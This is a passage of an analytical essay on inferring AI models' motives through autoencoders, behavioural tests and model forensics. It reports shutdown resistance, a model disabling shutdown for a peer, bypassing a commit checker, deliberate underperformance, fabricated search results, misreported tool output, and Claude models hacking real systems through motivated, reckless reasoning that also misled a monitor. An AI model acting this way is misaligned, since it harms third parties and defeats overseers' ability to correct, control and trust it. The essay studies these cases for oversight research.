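This supports the objection for claims about the text, although the 60.2% may be too low. The test depended on the original descriptions being true, but verbalizers often get details wrong, and replacing one false claim with another shouldn't make the reconstruction worse. The test also didn't cover claims about what the model was trying to do. Still, the reconstructor had the real activation to compare with, which a human reader wouldn't have. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) notes that users of these autoencoders still rely mainly on the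 reconstruction score.

### Tests with known answers

A model with a planted motive offers a better check on claims about purpose. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku trained to exploit the biases of reward models, like the model that suggested chocolate for soup. They asked an AI agent to investigate this version without access to its training data. According to Anthropic, agents with a natural language autoencoder found the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts, and agents with other tools found it in under 3%.

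The descriptions can point to a real motive, although most investigations still failed. The choice of layer made a large difference. An autoencoder trained just before the middle of the model produced descriptions that explicitly mentioned reward-model biases. Descriptions from one trained at a later layer identified particular habits but not the motive behind them, so an auditor using only that layer could have mistaken the model's behaviour for unrelated quirks.

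Bazzani and Mossing (2026) ran further tests with Qwen3-8B in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*. In one, the model had to identify a blog author's age group, the period of a book or a writer's native language. It was usually more accurate when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text itself. The descriptions apparently brought out information that the model could not report directly. The verbalizer is a full language model, so it may also have added inferences that go beyond what the activation contains.

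Another test checked whether descriptions of activations could reveal what caused an answer. The researchers gave Qwen 30 multiple-choice questions with a black square beside the right option, then one with the square beside a wrong option. If Qwen answered the last question incorrectly, they removed the square to see whether the answer changed. A judge then had to tell from a description of the activation at the square whether the square had caused the mistake. Scores improved early in training, then stopped improving despite further training and a better design.

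This may be because a single activation contains little information about what the model would have done under other conditions. Bazzani and Mossing cite a 2026 study by Karvonen and colleagues, *Would This Change Your Answer?*, which compared ways of predicting whether editing a prompt would change a model's behaviour. Natural language autoencoders gave no improvement over reading the transcript alone. In *Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence but don't report whether it changed*, jaisood also found that descriptions from two released autoencoders could name an influence but did not report whether it had changed the outcome.

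More training doesn't necessarily make the descriptions more useful to an auditor. On Qwen3-8B, they became worse at revealing how the model solved maths problems even as reconstruction continued to improve. Bazzani and Mossing reduced false claims by having a judge model reward accurate statements during a short final stage of training. When they had previously used the judge throughout training, the descriptions became vague. The judge could check statements about the text and its likely continuation, but under its instructions, claims about the model's inner state were neither rewarded nor penalised. Descriptions trained this way may therefore look more reliable without being any more accurate about the model's beliefs or purposes.

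Descriptions of activations can reveal something the model did not write in its chain of thought. Unlike the written steps, they play no part in producing the decision. Each activation takes hundreds of tokens to describe, which is too many for routine monitoring of long transcripts. An overseer who has both can use the descriptions to look for omissions in the written reasoning, but shouldn't assume that the description is right when the two conflict.

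### What an overseer can do with a description

The verbalizer is a separately trained copy that did not make the decision, so its description is not the model's own testimony. Šekrst and Geld argue that a report counts as evidence about a state only if the state caused the report and the report is about that state. Feeding the activation to the verbalizer meets the causal condition, but it doesn't show that the verbalizer's words about beliefs and purposes refer to what the state does. The verbalizer also has no record of accuracy on such claims that would justify trusting it.

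As mechanistic evidence, an unedited description of an activation shows little more than that some information can be decoded from the activation, and even that is uncertain for any one detail. The evidence is stronger if editing the description yields a steering direction that changes the decision as predicted. But like other steering, this doesn't show that the original decision depended on the state.

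A description is most useful as a hypothesis. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using it that way, by looking for themes that recur across several tokens and then checking them by another method. For example, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the descriptions repeatedly referred to Russian well before the switch. The researchers suspected faulty training data, and later found examples in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the responses. In another case, attribution graphs supported a description's account of why the model had misreported a tool's result.

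Šekrst and Geld reply that this advice works best where it is least needed, because nobody has an independent record of a real model's hidden goals or suspicions. This is a serious limitation, but researchers can still test the consequences of beliefs and goals. They suggest editing a clause about purpose and running both versions through the reconstructor. If the reconstruction doesn't change, the score was never evidence for the clause. If it does change, researchers can steer the model with the difference between the two reconstructions and see whether it behaves as the edited clause implies.

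Suppose a description of the baker's application says "applicant from the eastern district, unlikely to repay". The engineer could change "unlikely" to "likely" and steer the loan model with the difference. If the original clause described a belief about repayment, the model should become more likely to approve the loan, and it should also give a higher estimate when asked how likely the baker is to repay. If only the decision changes, the edit may simply have pushed the model towards "approve".

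## Inferring a model's reasons from its behaviour

An auditor who can't look inside the loan model can still learn a good deal about why it rejects people from the baker's district. The auditor lists the reasons that could explain the rejections, works out what each would lead the model to do in a new situation, and then tests the model there.

The paired applications have already shown a gap in rejections between the district and elsewhere. The auditor thinks of three explanations and tries two changes:

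| Possible explanation | A public fund guarantees repayment | The application mentions the district by name, without the postcode |
|---|---|---|
| The model expects people there to default | The gap closes | The gap remains |
| The model is trying to keep loans out of the district | The gap remains | The gap remains |
| The model learned from old files to react to the postcode | The gap remains | The gap closes |

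Each explanation predicts a different pair of results, so the auditor can tell them apart without any access to activations.

The obvious motive is sometimes wrong. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, discuss an AI system that learned to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs past obstacles to reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the system seemed to be trying to reach the coin. When researchers put the coin directly in front of the character, the system ignored it and kept running to the end. A system trained with coins in many different places did pursue the coin.

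### A definition of intention

Ward and colleagues use this kind of test to define intention. An agent intended to cause an outcome with its action if some other action would have been just as good for the agent, had that other action been certain to cause the outcome. Alice waters her plants to make them grow, and wouldn't bother if they were sure to grow anyway. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. He would leave the garage alone if he were going to get the money anyway, but he would still burn it down if the car were going to be destroyed anyway. So he intended to get the money but not to destroy the car, even though he knew the fire would destroy it.

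In the formal version, a policy is a rule for what to do in each situation, and *Y* is a set of outcomes. The agent intended *Y* if, for some alternative policy,

expected value of the agent's policy ≤ expected value of the alternative, with *Y* fixed as the agent's policy would have left it

and no smaller set of outcomes passes the same test. The last condition excludes side effects such as the car. It still allows for joint reasons, as when someone gives to charity to help people, to impress friends and to pay less tax, but would keep the money if giving it away brought only one of these benefits. The full definition also fixes outcomes only in the circumstances where the agent meant to bring them about, so a lucky accident doesn't count as intended.

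Suppose the model deciding on the baker's loan considers only the bank's gains and losses, and estimates a 20% chance that the baker will default. In this example, whose numbers are invented, the bank would earn $2,000 in interest if the baker repaid and lose the full $18,000 otherwise.

| Option | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Reject | $0 |
| Approve | 0.8 × $2,000 − 0.2 × $18,000 = −$2,000 |
| Approve, with any loss ruled out | 0.8 × $2,000 = $1,600 |
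| Approve, with the baker certain to go without a new oven | −$2,000 |

The model rejects the baker's application because it values rejection at $0 and approval at −$2,000. If approval could not lead to a loss, it would be at least as good as rejection, so the model intended to avoid the loss. Approval would be no more attractive if the baker got no oven either way, so the model did not intend to deprive the baker of one.

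An auditor rarely knows what a model believes and values, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural version, which depends only on whether the agent acts differently once the outcome is certain. They prove that the two versions agree if the agent always chooses the best policy, whatever researchers change, and departs from its original policy only when it gains by doing so. They argue that GPT-4 is close enough to such an agent for the test to be useful. In one example, a user who feared a heart attack asked GPT-4 about chewing aspirin, and it told them to call for emergency help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. By this test, GPT-4 intended its first answer to get the user to seek help.

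The test can also give a strange result. GPT-4 translated a set of French instructions for making C-4, an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make C-4. Applied mechanically, the definition implies that GPT-4 translated the instructions in order to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive. Alternatively, the mention of C-4 may have made it give more weight to avoiding harm. In both cases, the added sentence did more than guarantee that the user would know how to make C-4. The auditor's repayment guarantee could have the same fault if, for instance, the model treats any application that mentions a public fund as more respectable.

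### Misalignment or mistake

Some researchers call this kind of investigation model forensics. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, explains why a developer would need it. Suppose a company catches its model deleting code that monitors the model's actions. If the model was only trying to make the system faster, a simple filter that holds destructive commands until a person approves them should be enough. If the model meant to escape monitoring, it would look for a way around the filter, and the company would need stronger and more expensive protection.

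The post calls a bad action misalignment if the system knowingly violated the user's intent, and a mistake if the system didn't realise it was causing harm.

*Model Incrimination*, by the same group, investigates such actions in two steps. The researchers first read the chain of thought for hypotheses about what might be driving the behaviour, then test them, mainly by changing the model's environment. The chain of thought doesn't have to be faithful, because it only supplies hypotheses. Since nobody has a record of the true motive, the researchers look for agreement between independent experiments.

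They practised on six environments in which models acting as agents did something worrying, including taking shortcuts on a coding task, deliberately underperforming on a maths test, and reward hacking (getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task). They found that reward hacking was strategic in leading models but not in weaker ones.

The post also lists ten worrying behaviours from earlier work for which investigators found more innocent explanations. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, made up search results when the real ones contained defamatory claims about Anthropic. It had mistaken those claims for a prompt injection, text planted to hijack a model, which it had been trained to ignore. DeepSeek-R1 did badly on purpose in a maths test after reading about what would happen to models that scored too well. It had often interpreted that information as an instruction to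 do badly.

Some of the explanations are less innocent than others. Claude Mythos Preview took overly aggressive actions because its drive to finish the user's task outweighed its concern about the risks. If it knew the user would object, this was misalignment by the post's definition, even if its goal was helpful.

### Kimi K2 takes a shortcut

One of the six environments tested Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from Moonshot AI. A user asked it to set up a type checker, which looks for places where code uses the wrong kind of data, and have it run before every commit, or saved change. Kimi then had to commit one small file, but the existing code was full of type errors, so the checker blocked the commit. Kimi could either fix all the errors or bypass the checker, which would violate its instructions. It bypassed the checker in 13% of runs. In its chain of thought, it often remarked that fixing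 the errors would be a lot of work, or argued that its own approach was more proper than the user's.

The researchers tested three ideas about what was going on:

| Hypothesis | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi avoids effort | With fewer errors to fix, it takes the shortcut less often | The rate fell smoothly as the number of errors fell |
| Kimi thinks it is supposed to leave the errors alone | When asked about the situation in the third person, it sometimes advises leaving them | It never did |
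| Kimi knows the developer would disapprove | If it can choose how much of its work a reviewer sees, it hides the shortcut | It chose the narrow review no more often after a shortcut than after honest work |

The post concludes that Kimi was actually lazy, in the sense of preferring options that took less effort, and that there was no substantial evidence of misalignment. It adds that this conclusion could easily be wrong, because Kimi might have suspected a test, failed to understand the choice of review, or been willing to take a shortcut but not to cover it up.

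Difficulty could also explain the evidence for laziness. A longer list of errors is harder to fix as well as more tedious, so a model that took shortcuts only after trying and failing to fix the errors would also take more shortcuts as the list grew. Comparing how the model handles many trivial errors and a few difficult ones would help separate the effects of tedium and difficulty.

The cover-up test measures concealment, but people often knowingly break rules without hiding it. Kimi's remark that its approach was more proper than the user's suggests that it had at least noticed that the two approaches differed. So the test gives some evidence that Kimi wasn't scheming against the developer, but little about whether it knew the developer would object.

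### Several motives at once

In *Why did my model do that?*, Aditya and Gerson asked Kimi K2.5 to improve an email seeking investment in a company. The company's files included a legal review showing that its main client was using its product for mass surveillance in Myanmar. Kimi added a warning about this to the email in 65% of runs. When the researchers replaced the surveillance material with something mundane, it never added one.

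They then removed possible reasons for the warning one at a time. Removing the ethical content cut the rate to 35%, about three times the effect of any other single change. The rate fell to about 3% only when they removed several things together. Moving the client from Myanmar to Sweden lowered the rate only after they had removed other reasons for the warning, so an auditor who tested the country alone would have concluded that it didn't matter.

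How often Kimi disclosed the problem also depended on who would receive the email. It did so in 88% of emails to the company's board, but in 29% of those to a reporter, 23% of those to a regulator and 11% of those to landlords. If exposing human rights abuses had been the only reason for disclosure, Kimi would presumably have told the regulator at least as often as the board. Aditya and Gerson conclude that the recipient's financial stake in the company also mattered.

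Kimi's stated reasons were a poor guide to these differences. Its justifications included many motives at once. Removing the ethical content had the largest effect, yet ethical concerns were not the motives it cited most often. Each stated reason may have been true, but an overseer who judged the reasons' importance by how often they appeared would have been wrong.

### Models that avoid being shut down

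The best-known dispute over an inferred motive concerns shutdown. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026), from Palisade Research, describes more than 100,000 trials with 13 models. Each model had to solve a series of maths problems, running a command to get the next one. Partway through, it was told that running the command again would trigger a script to shut it down. The researchers counted it as resisting if it answered later problems, which it could do only by interfering with the shutdown.

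*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) summarises the results for three of the most capable models: OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4. They resisted shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. A request to allow the shutdown reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 67% of the time when told that the shutdown should go ahead even if it interfered with the task. Its rate fell to 2% only when the prompt gave shutdown priority over "literally any other instruction". Schlatter and colleagues found that models were less likely to obey an instruction to allow shutdown when it was in the system prompt, which holds a developer's standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message. Some models interfered with shutdown up to 97% of the time despite an explicit instruction not to.

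Google DeepMind's interpretability team thought the models might simply be unsure which instruction took priority, since the user had asked them both to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown. The team built its own version of the test and counted a model as complying only if it immediately ran the shutdown command. Gemini 2.5 Pro complied 7% of the time when nobody had told it to allow a shutdown, and 84% when the user had. It complied in all 1,000 trials when the user made clear that shutdown took priority over the problems and that complying meant running the command. The same wording eliminated resistance in o3 and o4-mini.

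Two further tests examined more directly whether the models wanted to survive. In one, the team told the models that they would be wiped and replaced by a newer model. In the other, the shutdown came after the models had submitted their answers, when wanting to finish the problems would no longer have given them a reason to resist. A model that valued its own survival would have had a reason to resist in both tests, but all three models complied every time. These results are evidence against a strong survival drive, at least in this setting. A weak one could still exist, since clear instructions might outweigh it.

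But a drive to finish tasks is also a motive, and it can give a model a reason to avoid being shut down. Ward and colleagues give the example of a robot that resists being switched off because it has to fetch coffee. By their definition, the robot intends to resist, since it wouldn't do so if it were guaranteed to get the coffee anyway. Almost any goal is easier to achieve while running, so a model with a different task could reach the same conclusion, even if it didn't value survival for its own sake. On this view, the clearer instructions overrode the model's reason for resisting in one situation, but a developer can't write such instructions for every situation in advance.

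The reply is that the goal's source matters. If a user sets the goal and can override it with a sentence, the model is much easier to control than one that brings its own goal to every task. Both sides can accept that the models were trying to finish the problems. They disagree about how far this tendency would extend to other situations, which a single maths task can't settle. Thorstad points out that nothing seriously harmful was at stake in Palisade's trials, and that most of the resistance that remained after models were told to allow shutdown came from Grok 4. DeepMind's tests did not include Grok 4, so they don't explain why it still resisted 67% of the time after a fairly clear instruction.

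Later experiments make task completion a less obvious explanation. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports on research at Berkeley and Santa Cruz in which models protected other models from shutdown. In 99.7% of trials, Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism for a model it had worked well with, although the prompts did not stress the importance of completing a task. The behaviour is therefore reliable in that setting, but its motive is still unclear. Gemini might, for example, have thought that the user wanted the other model kept running, and researchers could test that only by changing the situation further.

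### The tool that returned 492

Behaviour can also look deceitful when the internal evidence suggests a more ordinary explanation. While auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, Anthropic noticed that it sometimes ignored tool outputs that were wrong or surprising. In one test, a user asked it to solve a simple arithmetic problem by running code. The right answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The system prompt described tool outputs as hidden from the user for security reasons, and told the model to report results accurately. Opus 4.6 answered 491 without mentioning that the tool had returned 492.

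This looks bad because the model replaced the tool's result with its own, despite having an instruction to be accurate and a user who couldn't check.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a natural language autoencoder to put the model's activations into words. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 while reading the problem, before it called the tool, and then looked back at that answer instead of the tool's. Some descriptions referred to deception and to something being incorrect, but only at the token where the model gave the wrong report. The researchers therefore think the model noticed the discrepancy as it answered and had not planned to deceive anyone.

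An attribution graph supported this account. Features for "ends with 91" were active across the original problem, before the tool had returned anything. When the model produced its answer, it attended to both this earlier result and the tool's output, where a feature for "ends in 92" was active. It attended more strongly to its own result and answered 491.

Calling the reply deceptive involves several claims, and this evidence affects them differently. The reply was misleading whatever caused it, because the user got the right answer but had no way of knowing that the tool was broken, and might go on to trust it with a harder problem.

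The claim that the model planned to mislead the user is much weaker. The competition between the two answers explains the 491 as well as a plan would, and the descriptions contain no sign of a plan before the answer. A plan could be missing from the descriptions, but then the only evidence for it would be the model's behaviour.

The possibility that the model knowingly left something out is harder to dismiss. A model computes the activation at a token after choosing that token, so whatever it registered there came too late to cause the 491. But it could still have added that the tool disagreed, and it did not. If the references to deception show that the model was really aware of the discrepancy, then it knowingly left a misleading answer uncorrected. That would be less serious than planning to deceive, but an overseer should still want to fix it.

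Changing the prompt could help tell these apart. If the model stayed silent because the user couldn't see the tool's output, it should mention the discrepancy when told that the user can see it. If its own answer crowded out the tool's, this information should make little difference.

### Suspected tests and divided models

All these investigations rely on the model behaving in an experiment roughly as it would elsewhere. Aditya and Gerson distinguish between a model that only notices that a situation seems artificial and one that works out what the test is for and adjusts its behaviour accordingly. Kimi K2.5 sometimes wrote that the funding email might be a test, but it behaved almost identically whether or not it did. Aditya and Gerson take this as a sign that the model was not trying to influence the result.

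That comparison can detect only suspicions that the model wrote down. Anthropic chose the main case studies for one of its audits from transcripts in which the model voiced no suspicion, but warned that this was far from enough to rule out subtler forms of suspicion. An overseer also can't assume that a suspicious model will behave better than usual. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes a study in which Gemini models recognised that a test was looking for a particular bad action and deliberately took it.

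Even without this problem, many motives can produce the same behaviour, and investigators may not think of some of them. Few people would have guessed that Claude Opus 4.5 was making up search results because it thought someone was attacking it. Model forensics therefore starts by reading the chain of thought for possible motives. A monitor that correctly answered every yes-or-no question about a model would be of limited use to an investigator who didn't know what to ask. If models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, investigators will need another source of ideas.

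A model may also have no single motive. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* credits Jack Lindsey, who studies model internals at Anthropic, with much of its discussion of this possibility. A model might represent a belief at one token but not at another, or one circuit might drive an action while another represents the action as wrong. The post suggests treating motives as simple factors that help explain behaviour across many situations, much as Dennett's intentional stance does. This approach works for Kimi's laziness, which predicted how often Kimi would take a shortcut as the number of errors changed.

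Inferring reasons from behaviour works less well for distinguishing misalignment from a mistake, which depends on whether the model knew what it was doing. In Claude Opus 4.6, one process produced 491 while something else registered that the report was wrong. An investigator might find evidence at one token that the model knew the report was wrong, and no such evidence at the token before.

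## A real dispute over what a model believed: Anthropic's 2026 security incidents

In 2026 Anthropic had to judge what several Claude models had known when they broke into other organisations' computer systems. The company was testing their hacking skills with exercises that required finding hidden information on a simulated network. It had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration let them reach the internet, and they treated real systems as part of the exercise. Whether this was an honest mistake or something worse depended on what the models believed. Their chains of thought seemed to answer that question. Claude Mythos 5 in particular wrote repeatedly that everything around it was simulated.

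### Two verdicts in six weeks

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, covered incidents involving Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.7 and an internal research model, and largely accepted what the models had written. Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, and thought it was arguably reasonable for the models to believe they were in a simulation. Anthropic added that the lengths Mythos 5 went to were not ideal behaviour, whatever it believed. Fortune (2026) then reported the models' belief as fact.

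A few days later, AISI disclosed an incident from its own tests in which Mythos 5 had also acted against real people. AISI was more careful about the model's state of mind. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that AISI's researchers were not yet sure when the model understood that its actions were real, or how far it believed it was in a fictional test.

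Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published on 9 September 2026, withdrew the July verdict. Anthropic now thought it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said it believed. The assessment identified two faults in the models. They reasoned in a biased way, interpreting evidence selectively in ways that justified carrying on, and they were reckless, tending to keep pursuing a task even when this could do harm. The assessment also disclosed a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had repeatedly tried to abandon its task. Anthropic has not examined that incident in the same depth.

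At least four hypotheses could explain why Mythos 5 kept writing that it was in a simulation, and they predict different things:

| Hypothesis | What it means | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Sincere error | The model weighed the evidence fairly and got the answer wrong | Clearer evidence changes both what it says and what it does |
| Motivated belief | The model believed in the simulation partly because this let it continue | It reads the same evidence differently when it has no task to finish |
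| Knowing falsehood | The model represented the internet as real while writing that it was simulated | Its activations contradict its words |
| Indifference | The model would have done the same in either case | Clearer evidence may change what it says, but not what it does |

### What Mythos 5 wrote and how it answered questions

Mythos 5 took almost 1,900 actions during the incident. Early on, it wrote that one website's defences seemed like those of the real internet. It next reasoned that going ahead on the real internet would be a real attack and not okay, then decided it was fairly confident that it was in a simulation. According to the July report, it decided this because it did not recognise the genuine authorities vouching for the websites' identity and because the systems gave the year as 2026. It never revisited this conclusion. When security companies' automatic scanners installed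 harmful software that it had published, it took the scanners for scripted actors in the exercise.

So the model had represented its plan as wrong if the setting was real, and the claim that the setting was simulated let the plan go ahead, though the model never tested that claim systematically. Anthropic also found five places where the model noticed signs that the setting was real and remarked that its next step would work either way. These remarks don't establish that the model was indifferent to whether the setting was real, because none came when it was considering a harmful action, and someone who cared a great deal could say the same about a harmless step.

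To test whether Mythos 5 could recognise the evidence, Anthropic showed fresh instances of the model each tool call's output in isolation and asked whether it pointed to a real or a simulated system. The instances judged 79% of the outputs to be evidence of a real system. During the incident, the model's chain of thought had clearly treated incoming evidence as a sign of a real system in only three cases, about 1% of all actions. In 72% it described the output as part of the simulation, and in 27% it did not address whether the system was real.

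This is good evidence that the model's ability was not the problem. But the gap between 79% and 1% overstates the bias. Anthropic asked the fresh instances directly, whereas the original model had to raise the matter itself. The fresh instances also had not been told they were in a simulation, and a fair-minded reader who had been told so would have needed more evidence to conclude otherwise.

Anthropic also stopped the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model committed to its plan, about 88% of its answers acknowledged that they might. This share fell to about 15% by action 250 and was close to zero when the model published the software, around action 1,400. The model had become surer that its actions had no real effects even as evidence that the systems were real accumulated. The share then jumped to about 40% after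 a compaction, in which software replaces the older part of a long transcript with a summary. The model's stated beliefs seem to have depended heavily on the text it was working from.

When the model admitted a small chance of real harm and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, it retracted the admission in 56% of cases and said that the setting was certainly simulated. It stopped or scaled back its actions in only 7%. In one exchange it put the chance that its target was real at 5%, then lowered this to 1–2% or less when asked why it was proceeding. Nothing about the target had changed between the two answers. The question had only made the higher estimate awkward to defend, so the drop is what one would expect if the model was fitting its estimate to its plan.

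Two smaller effects support the same conclusion. The model acknowledged possible harm in 27% of answers when the question was presented as a private note that no operator would read, and in 13% otherwise. It was also slightly less likely to acknowledge harm just after a dangerous action (13%) than after a harmless one (17%). Anthropic interprets the privacy effect as a sign that the model suppresses its concerns when communicating with people. But telling a model that nobody will read its answer may itself suggest that it has something to confess, and Anthropic found that the wording of questions generally affected the answers.

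### Making the setting look more real

The resampling experiments tested what the model would do, so they relied less on its own account. Anthropic returned to two early points in the transcript: action 58, where the model was only looking around, and action 67, where it was about to commit to its plan. Anthropic edited the preceding evidence to make the setting look more real or more simulated, then reran the model for five turns.

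At action 67, clearer signs that the target was real raised the share of runs in which the model wrote that it might be real from about 11% to 88%. The share in which the model acted outside its intended environment stayed at about 45%. At action 58, it did so in between 74% and 89% of runs, and the edits had no clear effect. In one run, the model wrote that it seemed to be dealing with the real thing or a very complete simulation, and that it was proceeding regardless.

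This is the strongest single piece of evidence for recklessness, because the model mentioned the risk and continued anyway. It's weaker evidence for complete indifference, since the model could write that something might be real without believing that it is. When Anthropic asked the resampled model whether its actions might affect real people or systems, the share of yes answers rose only from 10% to 17%, with overlapping error bars. The edits may therefore have changed the model's beliefs much less than the 88% suggests.

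In another edit, Anthropic added one line to a tool's output stating explicitly that the host was live on the public internet and not a replica. The model then never took the original route, although in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. A completely indifferent model would have had no reason to change course or look for a simulated alternative.

Anthropic also suspected that the model kept going partly because it had already started. Near points where the model had acted harmfully, Anthropic inserted a user message saying that only systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped 90% of the time when the message came immediately before its next turn, 40% of the time when three of its own turns came in between, and never without the message. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect and thinks it may have contributed to the biased reasoning.

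### What the activations suggested

Anthropic applied a natural language autoencoder and the T-lens to the model's activations. The T-lens measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation that comes before a given word.

- In sentences that called the environment simulated, the T-lens showed raised activity for words such as "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6% of tokens, compared with 8.2% in matched sentences. The sentences themselves contained no hedging.
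- The model explicitly called its environment simulated in its reasoning for 234 actions. For 44 of these (19%), the autoencoder's descriptions indicated that something was real, though the surrounding text did not.
- In 103 of 2,430 answers in which the model had told questioners that its actions were harmless (4%), the descriptions repeatedly mentioned rationalisation, with phrases such as "building a justification for continuing".

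Anthropic considers these results inconclusive on their own and only weak evidence that the model's statements did not fully reflect its internal state. That seems right, because the difference in hedging is small, the 19% has no matched comparison, and "real" in a description can mean several things. For example, one description mentioned that a real payment page had loaded, which might mean only that the page worked. Anthropic also points out that the model was writing an argument for continuing, so the descriptions of rationalisation may have described that text. These descriptions could also be wrong, since autoencoder descriptions often have incorrect details.

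Despite the July mistake, Anthropic says it trusts chains of thought and follow-up answers more than resampling or activation analyses, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. But its case against Mythos 5 rests mostly on comparing what the model said or did under different conditions, and doesn't depend on taking the model's words at face value. Anthropic has most confidence in these comparisons because other language models graded most of the outputs, and any constant grading error matters less when comparing conditions.

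### Different verdicts on two other models

The same methods led to a milder verdict on the internal research model, which Anthropic considers about as capable as Mythos 5. After its assigned target shut down, this model used about 50,000 tokens investigating whether the internet was real, and concluded that it was inside a sealed replica. It then broke into an outside system, but stopped when it recognised the name of a real company.

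In July Anthropic had cited that decision to stop as the behaviour it most wanted to see, but resampling made the decision look more like luck. When Anthropic reran the model from that point, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of runs. It never backed off when the company's details were made to look fictional, and it always did when Anthropic started the model's reasoning with a statement that the setting was real. The model did respond to evidence that the setting was real, but too rarely for one good outcome to be a reliable guide to its usual behaviour.

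Its reading of the evidence was also biased, though less than Mythos 5's. While deliberating, it treated 31% of its observations as signs of a real internet, while fresh instances treated 66% of the same observations that way. When Anthropic asked about this, the model conceded at least some bias in every answer, and in 28% of answers it also changed its conclusion to say that the setting was real.

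In another experiment, Anthropic told the research model that it could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. Starting from the point where it discovered that its target was gone, the model abandoned the task within four turns every time. This suggests that the pressure to finish, with no permitted way to stop, strongly influenced what followed.

Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that the system was real. It wrote that it had reached a real company's website, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because the company's name nearly matched the fictional target's and the test network could reach it. When Anthropic asked whether it was authorised to use the system, it said yes 75% of the time. When Anthropic then asked who had authorised it, it always conceded that it had no authorisation.

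Further evidence that the system was real made little difference to this model's behavior. It acted on the real system in about 69% of unmodified runs and about 67% of runs where Anthropic inserted a record showing that the company had existed for years. A system notice that access was not permitted reduced the rate to about 23%, and in those runs the model mostly limited itself to reading. A firmer note from the operator reduced the rate to zero.

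| | Mythos 5 | Research model | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it wrote about the setting | Everything was simulated | Everything was a replica, until it recognised a real company | The company was real but part of the exercise |
| Response to more signs of reality | Acknowledged them more often but kept going | Sometimes backed off | None |
| What reliably stopped it | An unambiguous statement that the host was real | The same statement placed in its own reasoning | An operator's note forbidding access |
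| Anthropic's main concern | Biased reasoning and recklessness | Biased reasoning | Failure to check whether it had permission |

Opus 4.7 responded to changes in the evidence about permission, but an investigator who tested only for beliefs about simulation could have concluded that it was indifferent to everything.

### A monitor that believed the reasoning

Anthropic also checked whether its monitors would have caught the incidents. One monitor, built on Claude Opus 4.8, reviews transcripts afterwards for sabotage and extreme recklessness. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because it classed the activity as permitted based on the model's claim to be in a simulation. When Anthropic removed the chain of thought and left only the user's messages, the tool calls and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

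Removing the chain of thought would not have helped in every case. The research model's actions alone did not raise an alarm, and the monitor flagged the incident only because the model had noticed the harm it was causing and written about it. The monitor flagged about half of Opus 4.7's actions during the attack.

Other safeguards did not depend on the models' accounts of themselves. After the incidents, Anthropic built monitors that block escapes from a test environment as they happen, and they reliably caught all of these behaviours.

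### AISI's investigation of the same model

AISI's tests produced a second case involving Mythos 5. Here the researchers had deliberately given the models internet access. Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a software project maintained by a real person with no connection to the test. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took actions outside the intended scope in nine of 43 runs. It referred to the people it targeted as "personas".

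Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, took a summary that the model had been working from and inserted up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. They then let the model continue in a simulation, and separately asked it about the maintainer. After about four additions, it said more often than not that an attack would be out of scope and harm a real person. But it kept attacking in every run they observed, even with all 16. When they also added a section with instructions not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

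This gap between words and actions is larger than the one Anthropic found, and it seems to conflict with Anthropic's finding that a single line stopped the model. Where the information appeared may explain some of the difference. Anthropic put its line in the latest tool output, while the AISI researchers put theirs in a summary of earlier work that also contained the old plan. Anthropic's scope reminders also worked best when they were the last thing the model read.

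Järviniemi and colleagues also examined the arguments that Mythos 5 gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained an instruction file for an AI coding assistant, though a human who used such an assistant would have the same file. They identified 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, and all of those they observed supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 gave more of them than any other model tested, including less capable Anthropic models, so a lack of ability does not explain them. The researchers conclude that the model was probably engaging in motivated reasoning, and that its motive was probably to complete its task.

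The AISI team's experiments have some of the same weaknesses as Anthropic's. They took place in simulations, where a model that says it is in a simulation is right, and they relied heavily on what the model wrote. The two teams also worked closely together and discussed their findings, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had worked independently. Still, the AISI team studied a different incident and had no stake in defending the model.

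### Which hypothesis the evidence favours

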